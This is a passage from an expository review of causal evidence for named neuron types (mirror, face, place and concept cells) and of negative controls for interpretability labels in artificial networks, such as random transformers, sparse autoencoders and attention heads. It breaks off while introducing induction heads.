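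Bougou and colleagues interpret the parietal code as a concept of the action, not a copy of the command to perform it. If they are right, cross-decoding can succeed without mirroring in the original sense. A cell that represents the idea of lifting should respond both when a person plans to lift something and when they see someone else do it, much as a concept cell responds to a person's photograph and name. The strict mirror account therefore requires a shared code and further evidence that the code is a motor command.

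### What defenders can still claim

Defenders can point out that a minority of F5 cells have a shared code, more than chance predicts, and that the brain might read those cells selectively. Two independent groups found similar proportions, about 20% of mirror neurons in one study and 28% in the other. To avoid the problem of changing definitions, Pomper and colleagues compare their figures with the 1996 study's as shares of all the F5 cells recorded. Strictly matching cells made up 5.5% of the total in 1996 and between 0.8% and 16% in 2023, depending on the criterion. The studies disagree more about the other mirror neurons. Gallese and colleagues found a clear relationship between doing and watching in most of them, whereas Pomper and colleagues found that most had no shared code at any time.

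The population results are also consistent with a partly shared code that other brain areas could learn to decode. But this shared code explains less the more translation those areas need to do to use it. Watched actions can already be identified more accurately from the population's code for watching than from its code for doing, so an area that needs to recognize them would gain little from converting them first.

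Defenders can also define mirroring more broadly, so that watching an action only has to activate some information used to control action, such as its goal. The format can differ from the one used when acting. Pomper and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with this definition, and one version of goal pursuit would fit it. However, the original argument that mirror neurons support understanding of actions depended on the same activity occurring during acting and watching. If the activity can differ, defenders need another explanation of how the monkey gets from the firing to the action's meaning.

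To make the name match the evidence, Pomper and colleagues suggest either calling the cells "self-other-action-related neurons", which describes when they respond but not why, or reserving "mirror neuron" for cells that pass the cross-decoding test. Under the second option, 32 of the 177 cells in their data would keep the name, nearly all of them for only part of an action.

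## Stimulation, silencing and brain damage

Even if a mirror neuron uses the same code for performing an action and watching it, the monkey benefits only if other parts of its brain use that code. Recordings can't show whether they do, but changing the cells' activity can. If an animal gets worse at a task when researchers silence some cells, it was relying on those cells or on something else that the silencing affected. Activating cells can show that their activity is enough to change what the animal sees or does, but not that the animal normally depends on them.

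### How interventions mislead

Few methods change only the intended cells. An electric current excites nearby cell bodies and also passing axons, the fibers that carry spikes to other areas. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a person with electrodes in several face-selective regions. Stimulating any one of four of these regions made distant regions, including some in the other hemisphere, less selective for faces. If a face looks strange during stimulation, the cause could therefore be in any of these regions.

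Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which induces currents in the brain with a magnetic coil held against the head, has the same problem. Keysers, Paracampo and Gazzola (2018) conclude in *What neuromodulation and lesion studies tell us* that disturbing one part of the network of mirror areas changes activity throughout it. Even in the stimulated area, the same TMS procedure lowered the response to watched actions in some people and raised it in others, according to *Primary somatosensory contribution to action observation brain activity* (2016).

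Surgery or a stroke can cut axons that only pass through the damaged area, so a patient may lose an ability that depends on the areas those axons connect. In animals, researchers can use toxins that kill cell bodies but spare passing axons, or muscimol, a drug that silences cells for several hours. Compensation causes the opposite error. If other cells or the same area in the other hemisphere take over, behavior may look normal even though the silenced cells usually contribute to it.

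### Faces that appear or change during stimulation

In 2012 Josef Parvizi and his colleagues at Stanford University stimulated the fusiform gyrus of a 45-year-old man with epilepsy. Two of his electrodes, a centimeter apart, lay over face-selective areas. When the researchers passed a current between them, he told the examiner, "You just turned into somebody else." He later explained that the face had become distorted, with drooping features, but had not turned into another person's. This happened during seven stimulations, but not during four sham trials or when the researchers stimulated a nearby pair of electrodes three times.

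The man insisted that only faces changed, but the researchers tested just two objects, a television and a balloon with writing on it, and he noticed slight changes in both that he couldn't describe. Stimulation didn't stop him from recognizing people in photographs. He misnamed one of five famous faces during stimulation and two of five during sham trials.

Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, reported a more specific effect in another patient. When they stimulated his fusiform face area, he saw an illusory face on whatever he was looking at, including an orange soccer ball and a featureless box, as the blogger Neuroskeptic (2017) recounts in *Facephenes brain stimulation creates phantasmal faces*. He reported no change in the objects themselves. When they stimulated nearby sites that responded more to color, he saw illusory rainbows instead.

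Schalk and colleagues took this as evidence that the area serves only face perception, and that the brain does not use the information about other objects that researchers can decode from the area's activity. The first conclusion goes further than the evidence. A patient who says that a ball looks the same might still have become slightly worse at telling it from a similar ball, and the researchers would have needed a discrimination task to find out. The result is much better evidence that activity in this area can make someone see a face.

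Not every face-selective site has this effect. *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas* reports that people rarely noticed stimulation of the fusiform face area, and that stimulating late visual areas produced at most simple shapes and colors. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing in the human temporal cortex* (2020), Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues recorded from 357 sites in eight patients and found 48 that responded more to human faces than to anything else they showed. Only stimulation toward the back of the fusiform gyrus distorted faces. A site's selectivity for faces is therefore a poor guide to what a patient will see when researchers stimulate it.

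Recognizing whose face it is may also depend on different brain sites from seeing the face as normal. *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* describes patients who suddenly couldn't tell whose face they were seeing when face-selective regions, mostly on the right side of the brain, were stimulated. Several of these cases involved regions in front of or behind the fusiform face area.

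### Apples, cartoon houses and shoes

Monkeys can do more trials than patients can, with more kinds of objects. In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) trained monkeys to judge whether two pictures shown in succession were the same. When the researchers stimulated a face patch, the monkeys often judged identical faces to be different. The effect was strongest when the electrode was at the center of the patch.

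Stimulation didn't change how the monkeys saw many other objects, but it did change how they saw apples, whose shape is consistent with a face, and cartoon houses. It also affected how they saw some objects that don't normally activate the face patches. In one monkey, a strong current lowered accuracy on matching pairs of non-round objects by about 8 percentage points. These results fit the evidence that face cells respond to features that many objects share, but current spreading to other cells could explain some of them. Stimulating more face-selective sites had a larger effect on how the monkeys saw faces, but not on how they saw apples, citrus fruit, teapots or clocks.

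A monkey can't describe an illusory face, so Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, developed an indirect way to picture what it sees. They trained monkeys to look at a picture and report whether their cortex had been stimulated. Software then searched for alterations to the picture that the monkeys found hard to distinguish from stimulation. In a conference abstract from May 2026, *Perceptography of face neurons*, the group reports that faces emerged in the altered pictures when the stimulated site was in a face patch, even if the original showed an object, but not when the site was outside the patch. This matches what Schalk and colleagues' patient said.

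Stimulating cells shows what their activity can do, but it may force them into patterns that never occur naturally. Silencing is the better test of whether an animal normally relies on those cells. In *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) used optogenetics, in which a virus makes cells produce a light-sensitive protein so that a laser can silence them. Two monkeys reported whether a face was male or female. The laser affected about a millimeter of cortex and typically removed a third of the spikes that a picture evoked.

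At 17 sites where cells strongly preferred faces, silencing lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points on average, and only for faces on the opposite side of the visual field, which these cells mainly serve. At 23 less selective sites, the laser silenced cells just as effectively but had no significant effect on accuracy. It also had no effect before the researchers injected the virus, which rules out heat from the laser as the cause. The drop was small, but the laser silenced only a small area. Every trial used a face, so the experiment didn't test whether monkeys also use these cells to tell other things apart.

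Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017), in *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, did include other objects. Two monkeys searched touchscreen scenes of 24 objects for a human face, a monkey's body or a shoe. Injecting muscimol into the face patch ML on one side of the brain reduced their success at finding faces by about 11%. Their success with bodies and shoes fell slightly but not significantly, and the drop for faces was significantly larger than either. Injections just outside the patch had no significant effect.

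The deficit for faces also shrank by about one percentage point with each session. Sadagopan and colleagues suggest that the monkeys learned to rely more on the other hemisphere, or on features that cells outside ML represent. If so, an experimenter who tested the monkeys only after many injections might have concluded that ML hardly mattered.

Round objects would be a more demanding comparison than bodies and shoes, because stimulation affected the perception of round objects most clearly. Researchers would need to silence a face patch while monkeys search for apples or clocks. If the monkeys also got worse at finding these objects, "face patch" would describe only part of what they use the area for.

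### Face blindness

Some people lose the ability to recognize faces after a brain injury, a condition called prosopagnosia or face blindness. It usually follows damage to both hemispheres or to the right one. *Selective defects of face familiarity associated to a left temporo-occipital lesion* counts only four cases with damage confined to the left, three of them in left-handed people. In *Prosopagnosia*, Josephs and Josephs (2024) searched Mayo Clinic records and found 487 possible cases. They note that researchers have linked the condition mainly to the right fusiform gyrus.

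This supports the view that people need the region to recognize faces, but strokes and injuries don't follow the borders of the fusiform face area. They often cut axons beneath it and usually cause other damage too. According to Albonico and Barton (2019), in *Progress in perceptual research*, researchers still disagree about whether prosopagnosia also affects the recognition of other objects to some degree. Some of the best evidence that the brain handles faces separately comes from a patient known as C.K., who could barely recognize objects after a head injury but recognized upright faces normally. If face recognition were only a harder version of object recognition, he should have found faces at least as difficult.

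Some people have been face-blind since childhood without any known injury. Gerlach and Starrfelt once tested ten of them and found that they had trouble recognizing objects as well as faces. In *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia* (2024), they gave the same tests to 21 others, whose object recognition was in the normal range. This difference suggests that the condition has more than one form, so we can't learn much from it about what a particular brain region does.

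### Patients who understand actions they cannot perform

In 2009 the cognitive neuroscientist Gregory Hickok used evidence from patients to argue against the idea that mirror neurons underlie the understanding of actions. If people understand an action by activating their own program for performing it, losing the ability to perform it should also impair understanding. But many people who can hardly speak after a stroke still understand words. Others can no longer make a familiar gesture but recognize it when someone else makes it. Hickok added that nobody had tested the claim directly by damaging area F5 in monkeys and checking whether they still understood the actions they saw.

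One of defenders' two main replies is that the two abilities often do decline together. *Continuous Theta-Burst Stimulation Demonstrates a Causal Role of Premotor Homunculus in Action Understanding* (Michael, Sandberg and colleagues, 2014) cites patients who had trouble both performing hand actions and identifying the sounds such actions make. Patients who had trouble moving their lips showed the same pattern for mouth sounds. But a large lesion can damage two neighboring systems at once, so a link between two deficits is weaker evidence than a patient who has one without the other.

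The other reply is that people can understand actions without mirror neurons, but that these cells add depth. Those who make this reply accept Hickok's main point, that understanding doesn't require mirror neurons. Their claim about depth can be tested only if they specify a task on which the added depth should help.

Michael and colleagues designed an experiment that separates several kinds of understanding. Twenty volunteers received TMS over the hand area of the left premotor cortex in one session and over the lip area in another. After each session, they watched half-second videos of someone miming hand and mouth actions and chose one of three pictures.

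| Task | What the volunteers had to choose | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | A still frame of the action they had just seen | Perceiving the movement |
| Intermediate | The object that fit the action, such as a key for a turning hand | Identifying the immediate goal |
| Complex | The object that fit both the action and the setting, such as a screwdriver instead of a key at a workbench | Identifying the goal in context |

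The volunteers recognized hand actions less accurately after TMS over the hand area than after TMS over the lip area. The reverse was true for mouth actions. A general effect of TMS, such as distraction, couldn't produce this pattern. But every session included stimulation, so some of the difference could in principle come from TMS improving performance.

### The dispute over "action understanding"

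The effect of TMS on each kind of action did not differ significantly between the three tasks. Catmur (2014) considers this the most important result in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*. All three tasks require people to perceive the movement, but only two require anything more. If the premotor cortex contributed to understanding goals, TMS should have impaired performance more on those two. She concludes that the premotor cortex contributes to perceiving actions, and that the experiment's title overstates the result.

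Michael and colleagues answered in *Unconvincing statistical and functional inferences* (2014). They argue that failing to find a difference between tasks doesn't show there was none, especially in a small experiment. They also reject the sharp distinction between perception and understanding. They agree that the area probably processes details of movement, but argue that people can use those details to work out a goal. Someone who misperceives how a hand is turning may therefore choose the wrong object.

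Both sides are partly right. Twenty volunteers are too few to show that the effect was equal in all three tasks, so the experiment doesn't rule out a contribution to understanding goals. But the original theory claimed that observers grasp an action's meaning by matching it to their own repertoire. That is a stronger claim than that the motor system supplies information about movement, as the eyes and visual cortex also do, and the experiment gives it no particular support.

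Clearer definitions of action understanding make a better test possible. *Conceptualizing and testing action understanding* (Thompson, Bird and Catmur, 2019) separates three abilities: identifying an action from the positions of body parts, identifying its immediate goal, and identifying the intention behind it. Recognizing a goal means generalizing across different actions, since someone can open a package with their hands or their teeth. Researchers could therefore disrupt the hand area and test whether people still recognize the same goal when the actor uses their mouth. If people fail only when the actor uses a hand, the area contributes to perceiving hand movements, but if they fail in both cases, it contributes to something more general. Thompson and colleagues found some evidence that mirror neurons help identify actions, but little that they help identify goals or intentions.

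Heyes and Catmur (2022), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing a further decade of brain imaging, patient studies and stimulation. They found that mirror areas contribute to low-level processing of observed actions, such as telling types of grip apart, but not to inferring what the actor intends. The evidence was stronger that these areas help people copy body movements, since disrupting them impairs that ability. The motor system also helps people distinguish speech sounds in noise, but it's unclear whether mirror neurons are responsible.

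Keysers and colleagues summarize the evidence more favorably, reporting that disrupting the mirror areas impairs the processing of goals as well as movements. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a goal. In some tests, including Michael and colleagues' intermediate task, participants identify which object a person miming an action would be using. Catmur would attribute failure on such a test to poorer perception of the movement.

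The Parma group has moved closer to its critics. Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues, including Vittorio Gallese, write in *Mirror neurons 30 years later* (2022) that researchers now broadly agree that mirror areas take part in perceiving actions, distinguishing speech sounds and imitating. They also describe several interventions in animals. In one, rats that saw another rat receive a shock froze less than normal after muscimol was injected into their anterior cingulate cortex, where some cells respond both to the animal's own pain and to another's. This is good evidence that the area influences responses to others' distress, but it isn't evidence about F5 or the understanding of hand actions.

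The human experiments also can't isolate mirror neurons, because TMS disrupts thousands or millions of cells at once. Only 17% of the F5 cells in the 1996 recordings were mirror neurons, so a premotor area could contribute to perceiving actions through its other cells. To test mirror neurons, researchers would need to silence only those cells in monkeys doing a task that requires them to use what they see someone do.

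### Place cells, from the water maze to chosen cells

In 1982 Richard Morris and his colleagues, including John O'Keefe, tested rats in a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. Normal rats soon learned to swim straight to it from any starting point, using cues in the room around the pool. Rats without a hippocampus did not, but they swam quickly to a platform they could see, so they were able and willing to escape. Surgeons had to go through the cortex to reach the hippocampus, but rats with damage only to that cortex did much better, so the cortical damage was unlikely to be the cause. Later experiments found a similar deficit when researchers destroyed hippocampal cells with toxins that spare passing axons.

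These lesions support a causal claim about the hippocampus, but they remove every cell in it, including those that respond to laps, rewards or elapsed time. The damage also leaves rats with some ability to find places. In 1990 Howard Eichenbaum, Caroline Stewart and Morris cut the fornix, a bundle of axons that links the hippocampus to other areas. The rats could still learn where the hidden platform was if they always started from the same point, but failed when the starting point varied. The rats in the September 2026 silencing experiment also needed the hippocampus only when they had to use the layout of their surroundings.

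Nick Robinson and his colleagues targeted place cells in 2020. Mice ran along a virtual track and licked for a reward at one location. The researchers found each cell's place field with a microscope, then used light to activate a small group of cells with fields near the reward. When they did this while the mice were elsewhere on the track, the mice licked more, as if they had reached the reward. This comes closer than most experiments to testing a cell's name, because the researchers chose the cells by the property in the name. But cells that fire at a rewarded place may signal the reward, the place or both. Activating cells for an unrewarded place, in a task where the mouse has to report its location, would distinguish a place signal from a reward signal.

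Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, reversed the direction of control by using a rat's place cells to move its virtual surroundings. Rats first ran on a treadmill to a series of goals in a virtual arena while the researchers recorded hippocampal cells and trained a decoder to work out each rat's location from their activity. The researchers then disconnected the treadmill and used the decoder's output to move the rat through the arena. To reach a goal, the rat had to produce the activity associated with places it had not yet reached.

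Three rats succeeded and a fourth failed. The three took about 15 seconds to reach each goal, compared with 7 when they ran, partly because the decoder added a delay. Their paths reached the actual goals much faster than they would have reached randomly placed ones. In ten trials the rats reached the goal without moving the treadmill. In a second task, the rats stayed at the center of the arena and used the same activity to move an object to a goal and hold it there.

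The experiment shows that rats can activate the code for a distant place on purpose, which is hard to explain if the cells only react to what the animal senses. But Lai and colleagues did not stimulate or silence any cells. The cells controlled movement through a decoder that the researchers had built, so the result doesn't show that the rat's brain uses these cells when the rat walks to a goal. A person can learn to steer a cursor with many kinds of brain activity, whatever the brain normally uses them for.

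### Concept cells: almost no direct evidence

The researchers who discovered the Aniston neuron predicted that a patient would need concept cells like it to form new memories but not to recognize familiar people. The case of Henry Molaison, known for decades as H.M., fits this prediction. Surgery in 1953 removed most of both his medial temporal lobes. Afterward he could form hardly any new lasting memories, but he still recognized many people he had known before. But the surgery removed far more than concept cells, so his case can't show that losing them caused his memory problems.

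In 2010 Moran Cerf and his colleagues showed 12 patients two overlapping pictures, each of which activated a different cell. The patients tried to make one picture stronger by thinking about it, while a computer read the cells' firing and adjusted the pictures. They succeeded in about two-thirds of trials. Because the computer relied on the cells' firing, this experiment, like the one by Lai and colleagues, shows that people can control the cells but doesn't show that they need them to remember.

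More direct evidence comes from mice. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues labeled the hippocampal cells that were active when mice received a shock in one box. When the researchers later activated those cells with light, the mice froze in a different, safe box. Activating a group of hippocampal cells can therefore trigger a particular memory, but nobody knows whether these mouse cells resemble human concept cells.

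The equivalent experiment in people is difficult because neighboring concept cells usually respond to unrelated things. Current from an electrode would activate cells for many concepts at once, whereas in a face patch most neighboring cells also prefer faces. A practical test might disrupt one small site while a patient learns several pairs of people and places. If concept cells at that site help store new memories, the patient should later do worst on pairs that include a person who activated them. But so many cells may represent each concept that disrupting one site could have no measurable effect, even if concept cells do help store memories.

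### Ranking the four causal claims

| Rank | Claim | Best evidence | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primates use face patches to perceive faces | Stimulation makes faces appear or change, and silencing makes them harder to find and tell apart | Silencing a patch while the animal judges round objects |
| 2 | Animals use place cells to find places | Lesions impair flexible navigation, and activating chosen cells changes behavior | Changing only cells whose fields are far from any reward |
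| 3 | Observers use mirror neurons to understand actions | Disrupting mirror areas impairs recognition of movements | Silencing mirror neurons alone in a monkey that must act on what it sees |
| 4 | People use concept cells to form memories | Damage to the whole region causes amnesia | Any selective change to the cells' activity |

Face cells rank first, narrowly ahead of place cells, because the activation and silencing results agree and because researchers compared the effects with those at neighboring sites and on other objects. The place-cell evidence is better targeted, since Robinson and colleagues chose individual cells, whereas most face experiments affected everything within a millimeter or more. Optogenetics could also test the early and late face codes separately, with a light pulse that begins 100 milliseconds after the picture appears.

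Mirror neurons rank third only if "understand" includes perceiving how someone is moving. If it means inferring what the person intends, they rank below concept cells, because researchers have repeatedly tested the claim about intentions and found little support for it, whereas they have hardly begun to test the claim about concept cells.

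## Finding the same cells where the function is absent

A cell counts as a place cell if it meets a criterion, such as firing mostly within one compact part of an environment. Researchers can test the criterion with a negative control, in which they apply it to a system they know lacks the function and count how many units pass. If many units pass, then passing is weak evidence of the function in any system.

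The control matters because of how a test result changes the odds of a hypothesis:

odds after = odds before × (pass rate with the function / pass rate without it)

Suppose someone thinks a brain area is as likely as not to handle location, and expects 40% of its cells to meet the criterion if it does. They record one cell at random and it passes. If only 2% of units pass in systems that don't handle location, the odds that the area handles location rise to 20 to 1. If 32% pass, the odds rise to just 1.25 to 1, a probability of 56%. Living brain areas that certainly lack a function are hard to find, but researchers can measure how often units pass in artificial networks that lack it.

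### Place cells in networks that recognize objects

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love looked for spatial cells in networks designed to recognize objects in photographs. They built a virtual laboratory and moved a camera to 289 locations in a small square area inside it, taking 24 views at each location, one every 15 degrees. The networks received these pictures one at a time, with no information about movement.

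The researchers then applied criteria from neuroscience to each unit. A unit counted as a place cell if it had a field of a suitable size, as a head-direction cell if it preferred a direction of view, and as a border cell if it was more active near one wall of the square than in the middle. Many units in both early and late layers met these criteria, and most units responded to a combination of location, direction and borders. Even untrained networks, whose connections had random strengths, contained units that met the criteria.

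A linear decoder could also predict the camera's location from a layer's activity. Trained on 30% of the locations, it predicted the others far better than random guessing or always choosing the center. Luo and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the units with the strongest place fields and retrained the decoder each time. Its accuracy hardly changed, and removing randomly chosen units had much the same effect. They concluded that place cells may be by-products of any sufficiently complex network, and that neuroscientists should stop cataloging such cell types.

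The place-like units appear because a small movement of the camera changes the picture only slightly, so a unit that responds to almost any visual pattern will be active over a connected patch of the floor. An untrained network has no spatial function, but the pictures it receives contain plenty of information about location. The control therefore shows that these criteria can't distinguish a cell that represents location from one that responds to the view. It doesn't show that such units would appear in a complex network whose input lacked information about location.

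### Whether the networks tell us about the hippocampus

The journal *eLife* published the preprint with three reviews, and the most important objection is about the preprint's relevance to the brain. One reviewer argues that researchers must show that real cells do no better than the control, as well as that a control exists. Luo and colleagues did not compare their units with recordings from real cells, and the reviewer thinks the units would do worse. Many hippocampal cells respond to location regardless of direction, but few of the units did, and the example units were more weakly tuned than real place cells.

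Real spatial cells also behave in ways that a purely visual unit should not. When experimenters move a prominent landmark, the preferred directions of an animal's head-direction cells all shift together, even in cells that fire when the animal faces away from the landmark. Another reviewer points out that spatial cells in rodents keep functioning in darkness, when a network that only processes pictures would have no useful input.

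The reviewers also question the decoding test. A decoder can combine hundreds of weakly tuned units, so its success is unsurprising and is little evidence about navigation. Retraining the decoder after each removal weakens the test further. Its success then shows that the remaining units carry information about location, but an animal that suddenly lost its place cells might not be able to use that information. A better test would be to remove the place-like units from a network that can navigate and see whether it gets lost.

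The researchers trained only the decoder on location, and it also worked with untrained networks. A reviewer's objection that they had in effect trained the networks to find locations therefore seems mistaken.

Luo and colleagues reply that they were offering a null hypothesis that anyone announcing a new spatial cell type should rule out, not a model of the brain. This more modest conclusion is sound. One reviewer adds that "place cell" only describes where a cell fires and needn't imply that the cell is for navigation. On that reading, the control challenges only the inference from a cell's response to its function, not the name. The evidence for that inference comes mainly from interventions, such as Nick Robinson's activation of chosen place cells in mice.

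### A chip with known functions

The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied is a different kind of control. Engineers understand the chip, so researchers can check whether a method's answers are right as well as count its false alarms. Tests of single transistors gave misleading results, but methods that combined many transistors did somewhat better.

Jonas and Kording averaged transistor switching within regions of the chip, roughly as fMRI averages over cells. They found rhythms that differed between regions, much like those in brain recordings. These rhythms were side effects of the chip's computation, though neuroscientists often treat similar rhythms in the brain as clues to how its areas communicate.

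The researchers then used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in one game it indicated communication between two independent parts of the instruction decoder, and in another it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

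Another analysis looked for patterns of activity shared by many transistors. Some of these patterns closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The chip needs both signals to work, but finding them explains little about how it runs a game. A method can therefore identify a variable correctly without revealing the computation.

The chip was in some ways an unfair test. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, with nobody playing, so much of what the chip can do was never used. They suggest that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also warn against generalizing from a chip to a brain, which has many cell types and can often compensate for damage. But they see no reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

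### Features in language models that have learned nothing

AI researchers can study the same system without its training, a control that is impossible with an adult brain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of each trained model and of versions with random parameters.

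A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, based on texts that activated them. It was then given texts with certain words marked and used each description to judge whether the marked words activated the feature. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect judgment would score 1.

| Model that the autoencoder was trained on | How well the descriptions scored |
|---|---|
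| Fully trained | Well above chance |
| Random parameters | Similar to the trained model, especially for larger models |
| Trained, but with a new random input each time a word appears | Near chance |

The descriptions of the random models' features can be accurate even though those models have learned nothing about language. A random network still tends to produce similar activity whenever it receives the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. "Active on the word *piano*" would then be a correct claim about what the feature responds to, whether the model is trained or random. The score measures the accuracy of such claims, but doesn't show that training produced the feature.

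Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different words activate each feature. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they became more abstract. In the random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few words. The researchers therefore claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something meaningful in trained models, not that the autoencoders find nothing meaningful.

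The method has done better in other controls. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and his colleagues found that description scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models. Adam Karvonen and his colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Results from one kind of model or data may not carry over to another, so researchers need to repeat the control for each.

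In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version they set the features' directions at random and kept them fixed, and in another they did the same with the patterns that activate the features. In a third, they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

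| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | Partly random autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to what the model reports | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying, because an intervention is usually stronger evidence than a description. However, these autoencoders still learned a good deal, since training adjusted whatever wasn't fixed, and in the third version a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. The comparison therefore shows that good scores don't require fully learned features, but not that the learned features are meaningless.

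In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues checked the features directly, using artificial data they had built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, chiefly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activity fairly well from the wrong features. When all the features were equally common, the fourth type recovered nearly all of them.

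### Selective units and important units

Even when training has made a unit selective, the network may not depend on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested this in networks trained to classify images in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They used the selectivity index from neuroscience to compare each unit's activity for its preferred class with its average activity for all other classes. They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

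A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The correlation was only 0.095 in a network that classified handwritten digits. In one that classified small color photographs it was −0.428, meaning that removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying a network through its most selective units could be misleading, although they had tested selectivity only for whole classes, not for features such as texture.

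Removing units one at a time can hide their importance if several carry the same information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a follow-up by another group that confirmed the result for single units, but found that selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when it removed many units together. In language models, removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

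Overall performance can also hide a large effect on one class. Suppose a network sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes, and removing a selective unit lowers its accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points. Its overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. If removing an unselective unit lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on every class, overall accuracy would fall twice as much, although the drop in any one class would be barely noticeable.

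Selectivity has a larger role in studies that remove groups of units and measure the effect on each category separately. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found that removing units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words impaired recognition in distinct ways. For example, the Kempner Institute's *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity* reports that silencing the face-selective units made a network worse at recognizing dog breeds. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing a model's most face-selective units impaired its recognition of faces, and that activating face-selective units biased it toward reporting faces whatever the picture showed.

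Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) combined these questions with the untrained control in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*. They used a strict statistical threshold to find units that responded more to faces, bodies or scenes than to every other category, then checked the preference with a second set of pictures. All 36 trained networks contained such units, but none of 20 untrained ones met the standard for all three categories. This contradicts *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021), which reported face-selective units in random networks. With a looser threshold, Dipani and Ratan Murty found some selective units in untrained networks, but the units' preferences didn't reliably hold for the new pictures. A strict threshold and a second set of pictures can therefore remove many false alarms.

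Units that passed this control still weren't equivalent to the brain areas that share their label. Across 515 photographs, the average response of the fusiform face area was almost identical from person to person, with a typical noise-corrected correlation of 0.98. Even the network that matched the brain best fell 0.32 short of the agreement between people. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (2026), a conference abstract by the same researchers, reports that the human area responds about equally to human and animal faces, but the networks' face units don't.

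Dipani and Ratan Murty also removed the selective units and used the remaining ones to predict brain responses. The predictions didn't depend on the selective units, and those units alone were less accurate than the whole layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this study and the 2018 one as evidence that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its importance for a task. But Dipani and Ratan Murty tested how well the network predicts brain responses, not how well it recognizes pictures. To compare selectivity with importance fairly, researchers would need to remove equally large groups of selective and unselective units from the same layer, then measure how much worse the network recognizes each category.

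## Labels for attention heads when the text changes

Researchers usually name an attention head after what it does in one task. They find the heads that the model needs for that task, look at which words those heads draw on, and pick a name that fits. The evidence for the name is limited to the texts they tested, just as the evidence for a cell's name is limited to the pictures shown in the recording session. But researchers can run the same head on thousands of new texts, so it is much easier to check whether a head's name still fits than a cell's.

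### From a task to a name

At position j in a text, a head's output is a weighted sum:

zⱼ = aⱼ₁v₁ + aⱼ₂v₂ + … + aⱼⱼvⱼ, where aⱼᵢ is proportional to exp(qⱼ · kᵢ / √d)

Each v is a list of numbers holding the information the head can copy from one position. The weights a are positive and add up to 1. To set them, the head computes a "query" q for position j and a "key" k for every position up to j, each a list of d numbers. Positions whose keys match the query get more weight, and the head "attends" to the positions with large weights.

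Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 of them. They gave the model sentences that stop just before a name. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the last words are "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". They built all the sentences by filling in names, places and objects in 15 templates. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

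To find the heads that contribute directly to the answer, the researchers changed only what each head sends straight to the model's output. They replaced it with what the head sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. For three late heads, this made the model favor "Mary" much less. These heads attended mostly to "Mary" and raised the score of whichever name they attended to, so the researchers called them "name mover heads".

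They also checked whether the heads copy names in general by calculating what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five output words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then worked backward from the name movers, found 26 heads that do most of the task, and sorted them into seven classes.

### Induction heads and learning from examples

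The best-known label for a head, "induction head", comes from a simpler pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. A head in an earlier layer copies each word's predecessor into that word's position, and the induction head uses this information to find the word that followed A. The weights below are invented.

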